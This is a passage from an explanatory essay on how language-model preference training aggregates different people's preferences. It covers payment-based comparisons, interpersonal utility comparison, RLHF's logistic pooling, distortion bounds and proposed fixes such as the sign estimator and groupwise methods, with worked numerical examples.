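*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) used this to improve the training of language models. Developers usually ask people only which of two replies is better. As with the video clips, the share of people who prefer one reply doesn't show how much better it is. Suppose two models are compared on three questions. The first corrects a dangerous medical error in one reply, and the second has slightly better style in the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the first may be far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm limited to such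 comparisons can always find the model a person likes best.

Five people gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to replace the worse of two replies with the better one. Each answer took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Models trained on these amounts predicted people's valuations of new pairs with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone.

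In one experiment, people judged two models that differed in only three replies. The payment-based method picked the model that the person preferred, or liked equally, in 90% of cases, against 83% for the choice-based method. Chatbots trained on the data with the two methods produced the preferred reply about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% with choices. Weighting each case by the stated payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The payment-based method did worse on differences of style, at 56% against 67%, because it concentrated on differences people would pay more for.

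The payments were hypothetical, but the results are good evidence that people can say how much one improvement matters to them compared with another. This evidence doesn't extend to comparisons between people. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling the developer's preferences rather than combining different people's. They also divide each person's amounts by that person's own standard deviation, which is variance normalisation. If Ana offers twice as much as Ben for every improvement, this makes their amounts equal, whether she offers more because she is richer or because she cares twice as much.

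Comparing benefits in dollars ignores the fact that a dollar can be worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose Ana would pay $20 for an evening of music and Ben would pay $5 for a film. In dollars, the music is worth more. But if Ana is rich and an extra dollar is worth five times as much to Ben, his $5 is worth as much to him as $25 would be to her, so the film provides the larger benefit. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have. That is reasonable for small payments by one person, but it doesn't follow that a dollar is worth the same to Ana as to Ben. One could correct for wealth by giving Ben's dollars more weight, but choosing the weight requires the same comparison between people that the dollar amounts were supposed to provide.

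Sums of money can also lack a common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense. In one of their examples, a government chooses which of two goods to tax. Two households have an income of 1 and a third has 2. A standard method values each household's position by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. Adding these amounts favours taxing the second good, which causes a total loss of 1.31, against 1.55 for the first. But no unit fits all three households' amounts. Taking logarithms gives them a common unit, under which the same percentage increase in everything a household consumes counts equally for rich and poor. Taxing the first good then causes the smaller loss, 0.65 against 0.88. Counting either percentages or dollars equally is a choice about how to compare households.

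### How preference training compares people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also combines different people's preferences, usually without anyone choosing a normalisation. Developers pool many people's comparisons and use the logistic choice rule to fit a single reward to the pooled data, as if one person had made every choice.

Suppose 60% of users gain 2 from answer A compared with answer B, and the other 40% lose 4. Everyone follows the logistic rule with a consistency of 1.

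| Users | Gain from A over B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 88.1% |
| 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| All | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |

B is better on average, but people choose A in most comparisons. The single reward that fits these choices is higher for A by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.14. Doubling the strength of a preference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of acting on it only from 88% to 98%, so pooled choices barely reflect the difference.

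Training thus compares people by how predictably they choose. If Ben answers carelessly, his choices look like those of someone with weak preferences, and they affect the reward less. Even if everyone is equally consistent, strong preferences count for too little. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that in a standard statistical setting, the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences that gives less weight to people who choose more predictably. In another of the paper's examples, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a larger amount. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large the loss, so training still favours it.

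### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the outcome can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst possible population. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same consistency, β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

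(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5, and more data doesn't lower it. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. About a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. Yet every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, because a few strong preferences balance many weak ones. If the shares were adjusted slightly to make the split exact, no algorithm could tell which answer is the special one.

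Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. When the trained model can change freely, the usual method's distortion is greater than the best possible limit but no greater than the square of that limit, which is 6.4 when β is 5. In practice, developers keep the model close to its original behaviour. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, because the fitted reward may be least accurate for the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by pooled votes, combine preferences in the same way.

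Nash learning also picks A in the example with answers A and B, because A wins 53.6% of comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the majority could value A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the minority A at 0 and B at 1. A then averages 0.3 and B 0.4, a distortion of 1.33, within the limit of 2.07 for the corresponding β of 4. These ratios also depend on where each person's zero is set, which is arbitrary on an interval scale. The theorems limit how much average utility can be lost by relying on comparisons once people's utilities are on a common scale, but they don't justify the scale.

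Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which fits a reward by counting how often its predictions match people's choices, ignoring how confident those predictions are. If disagreement is symmetric around the average, the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, so with enough data the estimator ranks options correctly. For example, if half of users gained 2.6 from A and half lost 3.4, the average would again be −0.4, but A would win only 48% of comparisons. In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The test didn't assume symmetry, so the method can help even when disagreement is uneven. But it gives the wrong answer in the 60–40 example, where the majority prefers the option with the lower average utility.

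Wojtowicz and colleagues start from separate estimates of each person's preferences and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. A single list of numbers, which they call the model's impact, determines how much each person gains or loses compared with choosing between answers at random. Because the group's welfare is a weighted sum of these gains and losses, developers can maximise it while limiting the harm to any individual. In the 60–40 example, always giving B lowers the utility of each member of the majority by 1 compared with random choice and raises that of each member of the minority by 2. If nobody may lose more than 0.5, the model has to give A a quarter of the time, and the average gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

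Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for methods under which nobody benefits from misreporting their preferences. One picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Another takes a vote on each question, counting only which answer each person prefers. Both keep people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but they ignore how strongly people prefer an answer. Maximising the weighted sum of people's utilities uses this information, but developers have to choose the weights and the scale for each person.

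A system can sometimes avoid the comparison by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that achieves the best possible limit on distortion for every group in a chosen list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a group whose members share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same mixture. A chat assistant could use this method to write differently for Ana and Ben, but a household assistant choosing what to play in their living room would still have to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss.
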